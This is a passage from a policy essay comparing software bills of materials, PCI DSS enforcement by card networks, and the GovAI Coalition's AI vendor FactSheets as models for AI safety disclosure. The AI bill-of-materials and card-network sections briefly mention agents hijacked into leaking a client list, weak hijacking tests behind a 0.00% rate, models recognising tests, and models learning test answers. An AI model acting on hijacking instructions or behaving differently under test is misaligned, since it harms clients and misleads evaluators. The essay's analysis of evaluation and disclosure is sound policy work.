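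A filled-in field can also be wrong. To measure how often, Bhuiyan and colleagues identified the components that 600 of the projects actually used and compared them with the SBOMs from four tools. The table shows the results for GitHub's and Microsoft's tools, the two strongest overall.

| Language | Tool | Real components it found | Listed components that were real | Correct versions, among those found |
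|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | GitHub | 57% | 34% | 22% |
| Python | Microsoft | 66% | 44% | 70% |
| Java | GitHub | 38% | 47% | 54% |
| Java | Microsoft | 98% | 79% | 96% |
| JavaScript | GitHub | 87% | 88% | 90% |
| JavaScript | Microsoft | 80% | 88% | 89% |

For Python, GitHub's tool listed more components than Microsoft's, but many of the extra entries didn't match anything the projects used. A buyer who judged SBOMs by their length would have preferred GitHub's, even though they were less accurate.

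Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Large Scale Empirical Analysis on the Adherence Gap*, compared six SBOM tools on 3,287 projects in C and C++, Java and Python. They ran the tools in October 2024 and newer versions a year later, producing 55,444 SBOMs. For each pair of tools, they divided the number of components both found by the length of the longer list. If one tool listed 50 components, another listed 20, and ten matched, the score would be 20%. Scores averaged between 8% and 13%, depending on the language. On average, a tool's newer version agreed with the old one on only about half of the components. A buyer who compared this year's SBOM with last year's could easily mistake a change in the tool for a change in the software.

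### Poor tools or poor effort

The studies by Chainguard, Bhuiyan and Wang can't show whether suppliers were careless, because the researchers or GitHub generated the SBOMs and no supplier had a chance to correct them. The results mostly measure the tools. In Wang and colleagues' tests, for example, Microsoft's tool filled in the supplier field for 62% to 93% of components, depending on the programming language, while GitHub's command-line tool filled it in for none. A supplier could greatly improve its score on that field by switching tools, without learning anything about its software.

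Some information was also missing from the projects themselves. Wang and colleagues examined 100 Python projects by hand and found 660 components in use, about three-quarters of which had no exact version in the project's files. A tool that read only those files could not have reported the missing versions. JavaScript projects often keep a "lockfile", which records the exact version of every installed component. Bhuiyan and colleagues tested accuracy only on JavaScript projects that had one, which probably explains why GitHub's tool did so well there. A programming community's habits can therefore affect an SBOM as much as the supplier's effort does.

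Other researchers looked for SBOMs that projects had chosen to publish, which are a better sign of effort. Novikov and colleagues searched 26,823 repositories, most of them among the most popular on GitHub, for SBOMs made for practical purposes such as security or licensing. They found 620 in 152 repositories, or about 0.6% of those searched. The files were reasonably complete, averaging 7.1 out of 10 on a tool that checks their structure and contents. *On the adoption of software bill of materials in open-source software projects* (Nocera, Romano and colleagues, 2025) identified 186 repositories that used SBOM tools. Fewer than half of these projects kept an SBOM with their code or included one in a public release, and only a limited fraction of the SBOMs had the minimum or recommended information. *The SBOM Gap* (Rabbi, Turzo and colleagues) audited 287 SBOMs from open-source projects and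 also found that many weren't ready for security analysis.

Together, these studies suggest that few open-source projects publish SBOMs, and that those which do depend on unreliable tools. They provide much less evidence about the federal policy, because volunteers who maintain free libraries usually have no government contract and no obligation to produce an SBOM. A company selling software to an agency has more reason to take care, and it can record the components as it builds the product instead of inferring them afterwards. Its SBOM may therefore be much better than the public ones. It may also be worse, because outsiders can point out errors in a public file, while an agency might never open a private one. Outside researchers can't settle this without access to the files that agencies received.

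### What changed anyway

SBOM tools and formats developed quickly after 2021. Xia and colleagues report about 20 vendors of SBOM tools in January 2022. Wang and colleagues selected tools for their study from 302 that SBOM organisations recommended, but only 87 of the open-source ones could analyse software and generate an SBOM. The Department of Commerce accepted three file formats in 2021, and the market has mostly settled on two, SPDX and CycloneDX, which are now international standards. A buyer can therefore ask for an SBOM without inventing a format or paying for special software to read it.

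CISA's new list also corrects some weaknesses of the old one. It adds the component's licence, the tool that made the SBOM and the stage of development at which that tool ran. An SBOM should cover indirect components as well as direct ones, and its author should state whether any missing information is unknown or withheld.

Private buyers' use of SBOMs is harder to measure. The Linux Foundation, which hosts the SPDX format, surveyed 412 organisations from June 2021 and found that 90% had started using SBOMs or planned to. Xia and colleagues interviewed 17 practitioners a year later and concluded that SBOMs were not widely adopted. Both findings could be true, since some organisations may plan to use SBOMs and never do so, and others may keep theirs private. Some large buyers have acted. JPMorgan Chase, for example, required suppliers to keep a list of software components. The federal policy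 probably encouraged this, as did the Log4Shell vulnerability and new laws elsewhere.

### Rules that can keep a product off the market

In December 2022 Congress gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) a much stronger SBOM rule for medical devices by adding section 524B to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The section covers devices that contain software, can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to attack. To get permission to sell one, a manufacturer must give the FDA an SBOM covering commercial, open-source and off-the-shelf components, along with a plan for finding and fixing flaws after the device goes on sale. Since October 2023 the FDA has been prepared to turn away applications that lack these documents.

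A maker of insulin pumps therefore can't treat an SBOM as one customer's unusual request. It needs the FDA's permission to sell the pump to any American hospital, so if it refused, it would lose the whole market. In the terms used earlier for a developer's decision to disclose, R becomes all of its American revenue from the device, and q is close to 1. No single federal agency could threaten a software company with a similar loss, particularly when other agencies might not ask for an SBOM at all.

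The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act extends the same approach far more widely, to most products with digital elements, from routers to accounting software. Its main duties apply from December 2027. Manufacturers must draw up an SBOM in a common machine-readable format and keep it with the product's technical documentation. Regulators can demand that documentation, order a non-compliant product off the market and fine the manufacturer up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is larger.

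The European rule requires less detail. An SBOM need only cover the top-level components, so the hospital portal's could list Axios and leave out follow-redirects. That is a serious gap, because Log4j was often an indirect component. The Act also doesn't require manufacturers to give the SBOM to their customers, so a hospital that wants to search for flawed components itself may still have to ask for one in its contract.

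Manufacturers submit SBOMs to the FDA in confidential applications, so outsiders cannot easily tell whether the agency's power to refuse a product makes the SBOMs better. That power should ensure that an SBOM exists and that someone at the company is responsible for it. But device makers can use the same tools that produced such inconsistent results in Wang and colleagues' tests, and a regulator that checks only for completed fields would miss many of the errors.

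### Where experts did not agree

The supplier field was easy to check but hard to interpret. Lodash's supplier could be the programmer who created it, the foundation that now hosts the project, or the online registry that distributes it. The Department of Commerce defined the supplier as the entity that "creates, defines, and identifies components", but many people also understood the word to include distributors. GitHub's tool left the field blank, and 10,000 SBOMs failed as a result. In 2026 CISA replaced "supplier" with "component producer", saying the old term had proved ambiguous, though it expects some ambiguity to remain.

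Experts still disagree about other fields after five years, even though the subject is fairly simple. CISA's 2025 draft proposed adding each component's hash, a short code calculated from a file that changes if the file does. The maintainers of SPDX, one of the two main formats, replied that hashes would mostly be useful for individual files and would not verify finished programs as intended (SPDX, 2025). They wanted the field to be optional. CISA kept it, but lets authors who have no access to the finished component mark the value as unknown. Wang and colleagues found cases in which two tools gave different hashes for what appeared to be the same file, which supports the maintainers' doubts.

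### Bills of materials for AI

The G7 governments and the European Union extended the idea to AI in May 2026, when the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published minimum elements for an AI system's bill of materials. These supplement the ordinary SBOM and cover seven areas: the document itself, the system as a whole, and its models, datasets, infrastructure, security properties and key performance indicators. Morgan Lewis' *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026) notes that the guidance is voluntary, though it could help companies comply with parts of the EU's AI Act.

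Software can check some of these elements but not others:

| Element | What a program could check | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Whether it matches the version the customer uses | Changes the developer made without renaming the model |
| Hash of the model file | Whether a downloaded copy is the original | Everything, if the developer keeps the file private |
| Earlier models it was built from | Whether the developer named any | Whether the developer left one out |
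| Known limitations | Whether the field contains text | Whether the text is accurate or complete |
| How the system uses data | Whether a link to the documentation works | Whether the documentation answers the question |

The elements that resemble an ordinary SBOM are the easiest to check, but even they need more work. CISA's list for ordinary software allows only one producer for each component, while the G7 list allows several for a model because one company may have trained it and another adapted it. CISA helped write both documents, which appeared about two months apart. A company that builds a product on an adapted model would need to know which rule to follow, and any program that checks its file would need to apply the same rule.

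A hospital that downloads an open-weight model can calculate the file's hash to confirm that nobody has tampered with it. A hospital that uses a closed model such as Claude or GPT over the internet never receives the file, so it can't check the hash and has to trust that the model it is using is the one the developer described.

Closed AI models, like other cloud software, can change after they are documented. CISA warns that cloud services change so often that sending a new SBOM for every change could overwhelm both the producer and the customer. Under Vought's memorandum, agencies that want an SBOM for a cloud platform should ask for one describing the live system. AI buyers could likewise ask for test results that describe the live model, since a developer may adjust a model's safeguards after pre-release testing and a customer needs to know whether the results still apply.

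Experts have not agreed on what a correct entry would be for the elements that matter most to safety. The description of a model should include its known weaknesses and limitations, but a developer could comply with one vague sentence or with 100 pages. A program checking the entry could miss superficial compliance, just as an analyst could. In *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026), France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, expects the list of elements to change as the technology develops. CISA's July document excludes the additional elements that AI may need from its scope.

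A coalition could still put the simpler facts about a safety test into a machine-readable file: the exact model version, the date, the name of the test, the number of attempts, the number of failures and who ran it. Software could then flag a result that was a year old or came from a different version, and compare several developers' results on the same test. It could not have detected that the attacks behind Claude Code's 0.00% hijacking rate were too weak. Someone would first have to choose a suitable test, and experts would have to accept that a low failure rate on it was meaningful.

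Interpretability evidence is further from that point because researchers don't yet agree on a standard test that every developer could run on its model's internals. CISA's rule on missing information would still be useful. The earlier question of whether a developer had looked for internal signs that its model recognises tests could become a field that accepts only a result, "not examined" or "withheld". Software could reject a file that left the field blank, but it couldn't verify whether an entry was true.

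## How card networks made merchants adopt a security standard

The SBOM rules with the most force come from regulators that can keep a product off the market. Card networks such as Visa and Mastercard gained similar power through private contracts, and in the mid-2000s they used it to make shops and websites protect their customers' card details. By Visa's count, the share of the largest American merchants that met the networks' security standard rose from 12% in March 2006 to 77% at the end of 2007.

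### From the network to the shop

When a customer pays by card, the merchant sends the card details to its own bank, the acquirer. The acquirer sends them through the card network to the issuer, the bank that gave the customer the card. If the issuer approves the payment, the acquirer credits the merchant's account.

Visa can control what a merchant does without having a contract with that merchant, because Visa sets the rules for the banks in its network. *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry* (Rahaman, Wang and Yao, 2019) explains that banks must show the networks that they comply with the security rules to remain members, and that acquirers, the banks that handle merchants' card payments, require merchants to show the same to keep their accounts. A merchant that loses its account can't take cards unless it finds another acquirer, and every bank in the network works under the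 same rules.

The card networks began issuing security rules in the 1990s, as thefts of card data increased. In 2004 they agreed on a joint version, the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS). Business Travel News, a trade publication, reports that the networks began to require independent audits after a breach at CardSystems Solutions, a payment processor, exposed more than 40 million accounts. In September 2006 American Express, Discover, JCB, MasterCard and Visa founded a council to maintain the standard and approve the firms that check merchants. Each network still decided how to penalize merchants that did not comply. This combination of a shared standard and separate penalties resembles the shared questionnaire that would be legally safest for AI buyers.

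The standard has 12 main requirements. Merchants may store a card number only if they make it unreadable to thieves, for example by encrypting it, and may never store the security codes from the magnetic stripe. They must also use firewalls, replace default passwords and test their systems regularly. The council's general manager said in 2007 that any IT director would accept these as good practice. AI buyers have no comparable list of safety practices that experts already accept.

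### Merchant levels and the three checks

How thoroughly a merchant is checked depends on how many card payments it handles each year. The table combines the checks that Rahaman and colleagues describe with Visa's count of its US merchants, reported in *PCI Compliance Among Retailers Growing* (Schuman, 2008).

| Level | Payments a year | US merchants | Questionnaire | Outside scan | On-site audit |
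|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | More than 6 million | 364 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | 1 million to 6 million | 1,011 | Yes | Yes | Sometimes |
| 3 | 20,000 to 1 million online | 2,596 | Yes | Yes | No |
| 4 | Fewer | About 6 million | Yes | Yes | No |

Merchants attest to their own compliance in the questionnaire. Rahaman and colleagues found that 271 of the 340 questions in the longest version concerned company policies or features of the merchant's software that nobody could check automatically from outside. A scanner could verify the answers to only 31. The researchers found no direct legal penalty for a false answer, although a network might fine the merchant after a breach.

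For the scan, an outside company checks the merchant's servers over the internet every three months for known flaws. In an audit, the auditor visits the merchant, inspects its network and databases, checks whether it has installed software updates, and interviews staff. Both are third-party assurance, but the merchant hires the company that does the checking.

Visa could concentrate on the top two levels, where fewer than 1,400 merchants handled about two-thirds of its US transactions. The six million merchants at Level 4 handled almost a third.

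### Fines, bonuses and cheaper fees

Visa had been fining acquirers for some time, by $3.4 million in 2005 and $4.6 million in 2006. In December 2006 it announced a programme that combined larger fines with rewards, aimed at the acquirers of the 1,200 or so merchants then at Levels 1 and 2. According to the announcement, which the trade site insideARM published, the programme had three main parts:

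- **Fines.** An acquirer would pay between $5,000 and $25,000 a month for each Level 1 merchant that had not passed its checks by September 30, 2007, and for each Level 2 merchant that had not done so by December 31.
- **Bonuses.** Visa set aside up to $20 million for acquirers. They would receive a single payment for each merchant that passed by the end of March 2007, or a smaller one if it passed by the end of August, provided that it had not suffered a breach.
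- **Fee tiers.** Acquirers pay issuers a fee on each transaction, called interchange, and usually recover it from the merchant. From October 2007 an acquirer could get Visa's lower rates for large merchants only if those merchants complied.

Acquirers also faced fines of up to $10,000 a month per merchant if they couldn't confirm that their larger merchants had stopped storing forbidden data.

SC Media's *Visa*, a news article from early 2008, reports that Visa charged acquirers $25,000 a month for each large merchant that hadn't passed and $5,000 for each medium-sized one. An acquirer with twenty such large merchants would have owed $500,000 a month. This gave it good reason to press them, and it could use its own contracts to pass on the cost.

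For a single merchant, though, the fine was fairly small compared with the cost of complying. Business Travel News cites an estimate by the research firm Gartner that Level 1 merchants spent an average of $125,000 on assessments and $568,000 on meeting the standard. At $25,000 a month, the fines would have taken more than two years to reach that total. The bonuses were smaller still, since $20 million divided among 1,200 merchants is less than $17,000 each.

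The fee tiers may have mattered more. If a retailer with $1 billion in annual card sales had to pay an extra 0.05% in fees, it would lose $500,000 a year until it complied. Unlike a fixed fine, that loss would grow with its sales.

### What Visa's figures counted

Visa published these compliance rates for its larger US merchants:

| Date | Level 1 | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|
| March 2006 | 12% | Not reported |
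| December 2006 | 36% | 15% |
| October 2007 | 65% | 43% |
| End of 2007 | 77% | 62% |

The final row overstates compliance because it omits some merchants. Schuman found from a Visa executive's slides that Visa had left out 38 Level 1 merchants and 302 Level 2 merchants after extending their deadlines to late 2008. If none of them had passed, the true rates were about 69% for Level 1 and 43% for Level 2. Level 2 merchants would then have made little or no progress since October, unless Visa had left them out of the October figure too.

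The correction also makes it harder to credit the new programme with the rise. Compliance among the largest merchants had tripled in the nine months before Visa announced the programme. With the missing merchants included, compliance rose by a little under three percentage points a month both before and after the announcement. The programme could still have helped, because the merchants that had not yet complied probably had the most work to do. But earlier fines and publicity about breaches may have persuaded many of the merchants that complied before the announcement.

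Visa also reported that more than 99% of large and medium-sized merchants had promised they no longer kept forbidden data. The founder of a data-auditing company told SC Media that most large merchants had not even found everywhere they stored card data. He had a product to sell, but his objection is plausible, since a merchant can't be sure it has deleted all forbidden data if it doesn't know where all its card data is.

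Reported breaches rose from about 220 in 2006 to 348 in the first eight months of 2007, according to Visa's slides. Schuman notes that better reporting may explain the increase. The figures also don't separate merchants that complied from those that didn't, so they don't show whether compliance reduced breaches.

### A shop with 35 planted flaws

Rahaman and colleagues tested how reliably a passing scan showed that a shop was secure. They built a working online shop and planted 35 flaws in it, including an expired security certificate and a database that anyone on the internet could reach. A scanner could in principle detect 29 of the flaws from outside, but not the other six, which concerned how the shop stored card details and passwords. The rules required merchants to fix 26 of the 29 detectable flaws.

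They then signed up with six scanning services as an ordinary customer would. After the first scan, they fixed only what the service told them to fix and scanned again to get the certificate. Two of the services used the same scanner, so they share a row in the table.

| Yearly price | Approved by the council | Flaws found, out of 29 | Flaws left when certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2,190 | Yes | 21 | 7 |
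| $250 | Yes | 16 | 15 |
| $2,995 and $495 | Yes | 17 | 18 |
| $236 | No | 16 | 20 |
| $804 | No | 7 | 25 |

All six services certified the shop with serious flaws still in place. All of them detected the exposed database, but only two required a fix, even though it is an automatic failure under the council's guidelines. None detected that customers could send their login details without encryption.

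Six services are a small sample, and some of the flaws they missed are hard to detect from outside. But that doesn't explain why a service would find a flaw and certify the shop anyway. Rahaman and colleagues point to the risk that a strict scanning company may lose customers to a lenient one. They also had to keep the services anonymous because some vendors' terms forbid publishing test results, so a merchant that wanted a strict scanner would have had trouble identifying one.

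The council can warn or remove bad scanners, and it tests them on faulty websites of its own before approving them. It told Rahaman and colleagues that it keeps changing these websites so that scanners can't learn the answers. AI models can likewise learn the answers to a fixed set of test questions.

In May 2019 the researchers ran 17 gentler tests on 1,203 real websites that took card payments. Of these sites, 86% had at least one flaw that should have disqualified them from certification, and 43% had two or more. Much of this was due to a medium-severity flaw on 63% of the sites, which loaded code from other companies' servers without checking whether someone had tampered with it. More dangerous flaws were less common. About 14% let visitors send sensitive information unencrypted, and 9% ran remote-access software with known weaknesses.

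Rahaman and colleagues couldn't see the compliance reports, so they had to assume that these websites had passed their scans. Some may never have passed, in which case the banks were at fault for not checking. The researchers call banks and card networks the "ultimate gatekeepers" but doubt that they can properly read millions of reports and questionnaires every quarter.

### Staying compliant after the audit

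Large merchants also have to pass an on-site audit, which Rahaman and colleagues did not test. Verizon's *2024 Payment Security Report* shows how well companies keep to the standard between annual audits. Verizon, which sells these assessments, uses results from interim checks done several months before the final assessment. Nearly all the companies had passed an earlier audit.

| Year | Companies meeting every requirement | Average share of controls missing |
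|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 48.4% | 6.8% |
| 2016 | 55.4% | 5.8% |
| 2017 | 52.2% | 7.2% |
| 2018 | 36.7% | 7.2% |
| 2019 | 27.9% | 7.7% |
| 2020 | 43.4% | 4.0% |
| 2021 | 38.9% | 5.9% |
| 2022 | 32.4% | 3.2% |
| 2023 | 14.3% | 4.5% |

Although full compliance fell to 14.3%, the last column shows that the average company was missing fewer controls in 2023 than in 2016, the best year for full compliance. A company missing a single control counts as a failure in the middle column, much as one blank field made an SBOM fail Chainguard's test.

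The later figures are also less reliable. Verizon had fewer reports in 2021 and 2022 because of the pandemic, and thinks preparations for a new version of the standard distracted companies in 2023. Its detailed percentages for 2023 all fit a sample of 63 companies, which would mean that only nine met every requirement.

Even so, in every year but one, about half or more of the companies had let something lapse. They most often failed the requirement to test their security regularly, which only 47.6% met in 2023. One reason, according to Security Management's *Payment Problems*, is that companies put off a scan until the month before they need a passing result, then find problems too complex to fix in time. AI developers might also leave the work until the last minute if buyers asked for safety evidence once a year.

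Target, the American retailer, was certified as compliant with the standard when thieves stole the details of 40 million cards from it in 2013. Rahaman and colleagues attribute the theft to insecure practices in its internal networks. The breach shows that a bank or customer couldn't treat the certificate as proof of security. It doesn't prove that the standard was useless, because compliant merchants might still suffer fewer breaches than others.

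The council has tightened the rules since then. Verizon (2024) reports that companies had until March 31, 2025 to comply fully with version 4.0. Among other changes, merchants must now keep a list of the scripts on their payment pages and authorise each one, which addresses the type of weakness Rahaman and colleagues found on most websites.

### Making merchants pay for counterfeit fraud

To make American shops accept chip cards, the networks instead changed who paid for some fraud. Criminals were copying card data onto the magnetic stripes of fake cards. A chip makes copying much harder because it generates a new code for each payment, but shops needed new terminals to read it. In 2011 and 2012 the networks announced that, from October 2015, if someone used a counterfeit copy of a chip card at a shop without a chip terminal, the shop would bear the loss instead of the issuer. Petrol stations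 had until October 2020.

Suppose a thief uses a counterfeit card to buy a $900 laptop. If the shop has no chip terminal, its bank takes the $900 back, which is called a chargeback. If the shop has one, the bank that issued the card normally bears the loss. An electronics shop that expects $40,000 of chargebacks a year would spend $25,000 on terminals, while a sandwich shop might reasonably wait. The payment record shows how the terminal read the card, so nobody has to inspect either shop.

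This rule tied a shop's costs to actual fraud, and no certificate could reduce them. Visa's fines for non-compliance, by contrast, were the same whether or not thieves exploited a merchant's flaws, and they stopped once the merchant passed its checks. The terminal served partly as a certificate, since a shop that had one was usually no longer liable for counterfeit cards. But unlike a completed questionnaire, it also made fraud harder.

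Merchants widely adopted chip terminals. Fumiko Hayashi of the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City reports that chip payments rose from under 5% of in-person card payments, excluding prepaid cards, in 2015 to nearly 90% in 2022. Visa (2018) announced that counterfeit fraud had fallen by 82% at merchants with chip terminals. That figure omits merchants without chip terminals, where criminals could still use fake cards.

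Hayashi's figures cover debit card payments at all kinds of shops, and they are less impressive. They show the amount lost to counterfeit cards for every $100 spent in person:

| Network | 2015 | 2017 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visa, Mastercard and Discover | 9.0 cents | 6.6 cents | 9.1 cents |
| Networks that traditionally use a PIN | 3.2 cents | 4.4 cents | 1.7 cents |

On the first group of networks, fraud fell and then returned to its old level. Hayashi suggests that criminals may have learned to put a damaged chip on a fake card so that the terminal reads the magnetic stripe instead. The issuer is generally liable in that case, so the shop has little reason to refuse the card. Fraud might have been even higher without chips, but the liability rule clearly did more to get terminals into shops than to keep counterfeit fraud down.

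The rule moved losses onto merchants. Hayashi, Markiewicz and Minhas (2018) found that merchants bore a significantly higher share of fraud losses after the change. In 2021, merchants on the Visa group of networks lost 7.9 cents to fraud of all kinds per $100 of in-person debit spending, while issuers lost 4.3 cents.

Overall debit card fraud continued to grow. Total losses at the larger issuers rose from 7.8 cents per $100 in 2011 to 17.6 cents in 2023, according to the Federal Reserve's *2023 Interchange Fee Revenue, Covered Issuer Costs*, and more than half of the 2023 losses came from remote payments, such as online purchases. The Federal Reserve says chips pushed fraud online, but Hayashi's companion study for the Kansas City Fed suggests a more gradual change, because the rate of remote fraud rose faster in the two years before October 2015 than in the two years after. Cardholders'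 share of all losses grew from under 2% to almost 22%, although they don't control which terminals shops install.

### Why AI buyers have less power

Visa pressured merchants as a gatekeeper rather than a customer, since it controlled their access to everyone who paid by Visa card. *PCI DSS and Card Brands*, by the law firm Manatt, lists penalties and the inability to accept cards as possible consequences of non-compliance. In terms of the earlier disclosure inequality, a merchant risked most of its card revenue, while an AI developer that refuses a coalition risks only the members' spending.

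Cloud platforms are the nearest equivalent to card networks in AI. Almost half of Anthropic's revenue comes through them, far more than most coalitions could represent. If Amazon, Google and Microsoft each offered only models that came with specified safety evidence, developers would find it hard to refuse. However, all three sell their own AI models, so rivals would suspect them of writing the rules to suit themselves. Developers could also keep selling directly to customers, whereas merchants could not charge a Visa card outside Visa's network.

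A buyer coalition could still borrow Visa's tactic of pressuring the intermediary. Visa charged the acquirers because they had contracts with the merchants and could negotiate with them. Large buyers could ask their cloud company for a discount on any model that came without the agreed evidence. The cloud company would then have a financial reason to get that evidence from the developer.

Merchants also could not avoid the standard by switching card networks, because all five of the council's founders used it. A merchant that stopped taking Visa would have faced the same rules at Mastercard. A frontier developer that loses a coalition's business, by contrast, can look for customers that don't require safety disclosure.

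Even full success for the card networks didn't mean public disclosure. Merchants sent their reports to banks and card companies, and Business Travel News noted in 2007 that outsiders had no central database for checking whether a particular supplier complied. Some suppliers announce that they passed. SAP (2026), for example, states that its digital payments software passed an assessment against version 4.0.1 of the standard, but doesn't include the assessor's findings. An AI coalition that copied this system might get certificates for its members while the test results stayed private. The value of those certificates would depend on who audited the developers.

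Each disputed card payment has a recorded amount, date and terminal, so the networks could measure fraud losses and write a rule about who bears them. Losses from AI are much harder to assign. If a hijacked agent sends a law firm's client list to a criminal, the firm may not notice for months. The cause might be the developer's model, the software vendor's design, the firm's own settings or a combination.

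A contract might still achieve a narrow version of the liability shift by making the developer pay for losses from hijacking unless it had run an agreed test on that version of the model and given the customer the results. The developer would then have a reason to disclose even if the customer never threatened to leave. But Visa's banks could take the money back from a merchant's account, while an AI customer would have to prove its loss and collect the money itself.

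## What AI vendors told a coalition of US public agencies

Since 2023, hundreds of American cities, counties and states have joined the GovAI Coalition, which has written standard questions for the companies that sell them AI. It is the closest existing example of a buyer coalition for AI, though these governments have far less power over AI companies than Visa had over merchants. Researchers have studied the companies' answers.

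### How the coalition began

In 2023 the City of San José asked companies how their AI products handled privacy and data, and the companies were hesitant to answer, according to the GovAI Coalition. Staff at other agencies had the same problem, so San José proposed that they work together. About 50 agencies met in the first week of November.

*How Cities Use the Power of Public Procurement for Responsible AI* (Polsky and Doty, 2024) describes an agency that was comparing bids for translation software when a vendor claimed that its accuracy figure was proprietary, which left the agency without a basis for comparison. In San Antonio, a city team tested nearly 30 AI products and then added its own AI requirements to purchases. Royall, who led the team, writes in *Cities Need a New Model for Incentivizing Responsible AI* (2025) that the team quickly found it lacked the market leverage to succeed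 alone.

*San Jose moves GovAI coalition into non-profit model* (Andrews, 2026) reports that the coalition had grown to more than 900 agencies and 3,000 individual members by April 2026. That month, San José's council voted unanimously to make it an independent non-profit. *San Jose reshapes AI coalition into nonprofit, eyes global role* (Macasero) reports that the Packard Foundation gave $150,000 for the change, which should take about nine months. The coalition also plans to raise money from events, training and private-sector sponsorships, which could leave it partly dependent on funding from the AI vendors it questions.

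The coalition has less bargaining power than its membership suggests, because agencies can join without using its documents. In March 2024, the coalition set a goal for 100 agencies to adopt policies or practices based on its templates within a year. By November it had more than 500 member agencies, so it could have met that goal even if four-fifths of them had adopted none.

### The FactSheet and the vendor agreement

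One of the GovAI Coalition's two main tools for dealing with vendors is the *FactSheet for AI Systems*, a form with 23 open-ended questions about a product's purpose, training data, performance, biases and limits. One question is "What is your current level of performance on these metrics?" The form also covers whether the vendor or an independent party has studied the product's accuracy or bias, and whether the agency can see the study.

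The vendor agreement is a standard addendum that contractually requires vendors to provide such information. According to the GovAI Coalition's *A Guide to Our Deliverables* (2024), it has ten provisions on matters such as performance, bias, human oversight, incident response and auditing. Vendors must also submit a FactSheet and keep it up to date.

In the process the guide describes, a procurement officer includes the agreement when inviting bids and requires vendors to complete the FactSheet. The agency's AI specialist then reads the answers and decides whether the product meets its needs. The agreement becomes legally binding when the agency signs the contract. Each agency can edit both documents, and some ask for a FactSheet only in early conversations with vendors.

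Washington, D.C., uses a similar process. The *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Procurement Handbook* (2025) from the city's Office of Contracting and Procurement places an AI factsheet and a contract addendum in the solicitation phase, when vendors are still competing for the city's business.

The City of Everett's *Govstream Service Agreement* (2026) includes such terms in a signed contract. Everett, a coalition member in Washington state, is paying the software company Govstream $460,000 over two years. The agreement's AI clauses cover all five topics above. Govstream must let the city monitor error rates, provide evidence that it manages bias, and give auditors access to its records and staff at no extra cost. Under the city's *AI Supplemental Terms*, failure to comply is a material breach. If Everett decides that an AI feature falls short, Govstream has 30 days to resolve the problem and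 must then show that the feature is ready for use or confirm that it is unsuitable.

Vendors can also submit a FactSheet without waiting for a sale, and the coalition lists it in a registry where agencies look for products. The coalition hoped to list 200 FactSheets by March 2025. In August 2025, the GovAI Coalition (2025) reported more than 50. The registry probably understates how many vendors have completed a FactSheet, because agencies may have collected others directly.

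### What the completed forms contained

Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Disclosure or Marketing?*, analysed 39 FactSheets that vendors had submitted by October 2025, some of them not public. They also interviewed nine people from vendors and ten from public agencies, for 60 to 90 minutes each. The researchers worked with the coalition's leaders and attended its meetings, which helped them reach people who might not otherwise have spoken openly.

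The researchers scored the forms with a rubric from the Center for Democracy & Technology, a non-profit. An answer got 1 point if it contained little or no relevant information, 2 if it was partly informative and 3 if it was specific and substantial. Two researchers scored each answer separately and then settled their disagreements.

Vendors did best at explaining what their products were for, and 16 of the 39 FactSheets got full marks on intended use and its limits. They did much worse on training data and performance:

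| Subject | Score | FactSheets | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | 1 | 22 | An object-detection company used datasets "collected with proprietary methods" |
| Training data | 2 | 10 | A chatbot company used webpages its government customers had published |
| Training data | 3 | 7 | A writing-software company used a random sample of text from free accounts, after removing identifying details |
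| Performance | 1 | 21 | A chatbot "demonstrates high accuracy based on internal validation tests" |
| Performance | 2 | 18 | A chatbot scored 79.5% for correct and relevant answers, against a target of 90% |
| Performance | 3 | 0 | None |

Of the 21 FactSheets without performance results, 18 mentioned a way of measuring performance but gave no number. Kuehnert and colleagues also report that 22 FactSheets received the lowest score for evaluation, so the performance counts may be off by one.

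The numbers that vendors did provide were often hard to interpret. One reported "90% response accuracy based on internal testing", which could mean 90% on difficult questions from residents or on easy ones the vendor wrote itself. Another answered the performance question with a "70 to 90 percent reduction in report-writing time", which is useful for a city to know but doesn't measure how many of the faster reports contained mistakes. No vendor reported results on a public dataset, so agencies could not repeat a vendor's test or compare two products on the same test.

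The chatbot company that reported 79.5% was more helpful. An agency could infer that about one answer in five fell short and plan for staff to check the answers. But a public registry lists this company's product alongside others whose makers claim "high accuracy" without giving a number. An inexperienced buyer might well prefer one of those, which gives vendors a reason to be vague.

These vendors had chosen to take part in a transparency initiative, so others might disclose even less. But a vendor might answer more fully when a particular contract depends on it. The forms also can't show whether a vendor withheld its test results or had none. A vendor might share withheld results under a confidentiality agreement, but if no results exist, someone would have to test the product.

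### Why vendors wrote so little

Kuehnert and colleagues argue that people expected one public form, the FactSheet, to serve too many purposes. Vendors saw it as advertising, because an agency browsing the registry might first learn of their product there. One vendor wanted to "maximize the eyeballs" on its FactSheet, and another promised on its form to "revolutionize government operations". Many agencies wanted to use the same form for due diligence, to decide whether a product was accurate and safe enough to buy. People at both vendors and agencies also used it to start conversations.

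An agency doing due diligence needs to know the conditions in which a product fails, but a company advertising that product has little reason to list them. Not every agency employee wanted technical detail. A city finance specialist told the researchers, "I don't care about the programming", and wanted to know how the product would solve the city's problem.

Vendors also worried that competitors would read their answers. Public records laws let people request many agency documents, so even an answer outside the public registry might reach a rival. One vendor feared that its information would go "right into your competitor's hands". Another did not want to disclose its methods because "that's our edge". A private company can more easily promise confidentiality, so a coalition of private buyers might get franker answers.

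The coalition did little to counter these incentives. Its reviewers mainly checked whether a FactSheet was complete, and left each agency to judge the quality and accuracy of the answers. Many agencies lacked the expertise to do so, and some relied instead on security certificates such as SOC 2 reports. Vendors could therefore get by with superficial compliance, as they can with security questionnaires, even though the FactSheet's open-ended questions can't be answered with a simple yes.

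### Whether a vague answer can still help

Kuehnert and colleagues recommend that agencies keep using the FactSheet to start a conversation, but check quality in other ways, such as independent audits, pilot projects and their own tests. Agencies could also tell one another how products had worked in practice. The researchers advise the coalition not to base a quality certificate on FactSheets alone, because a vendor could earn the certificate by writing well.

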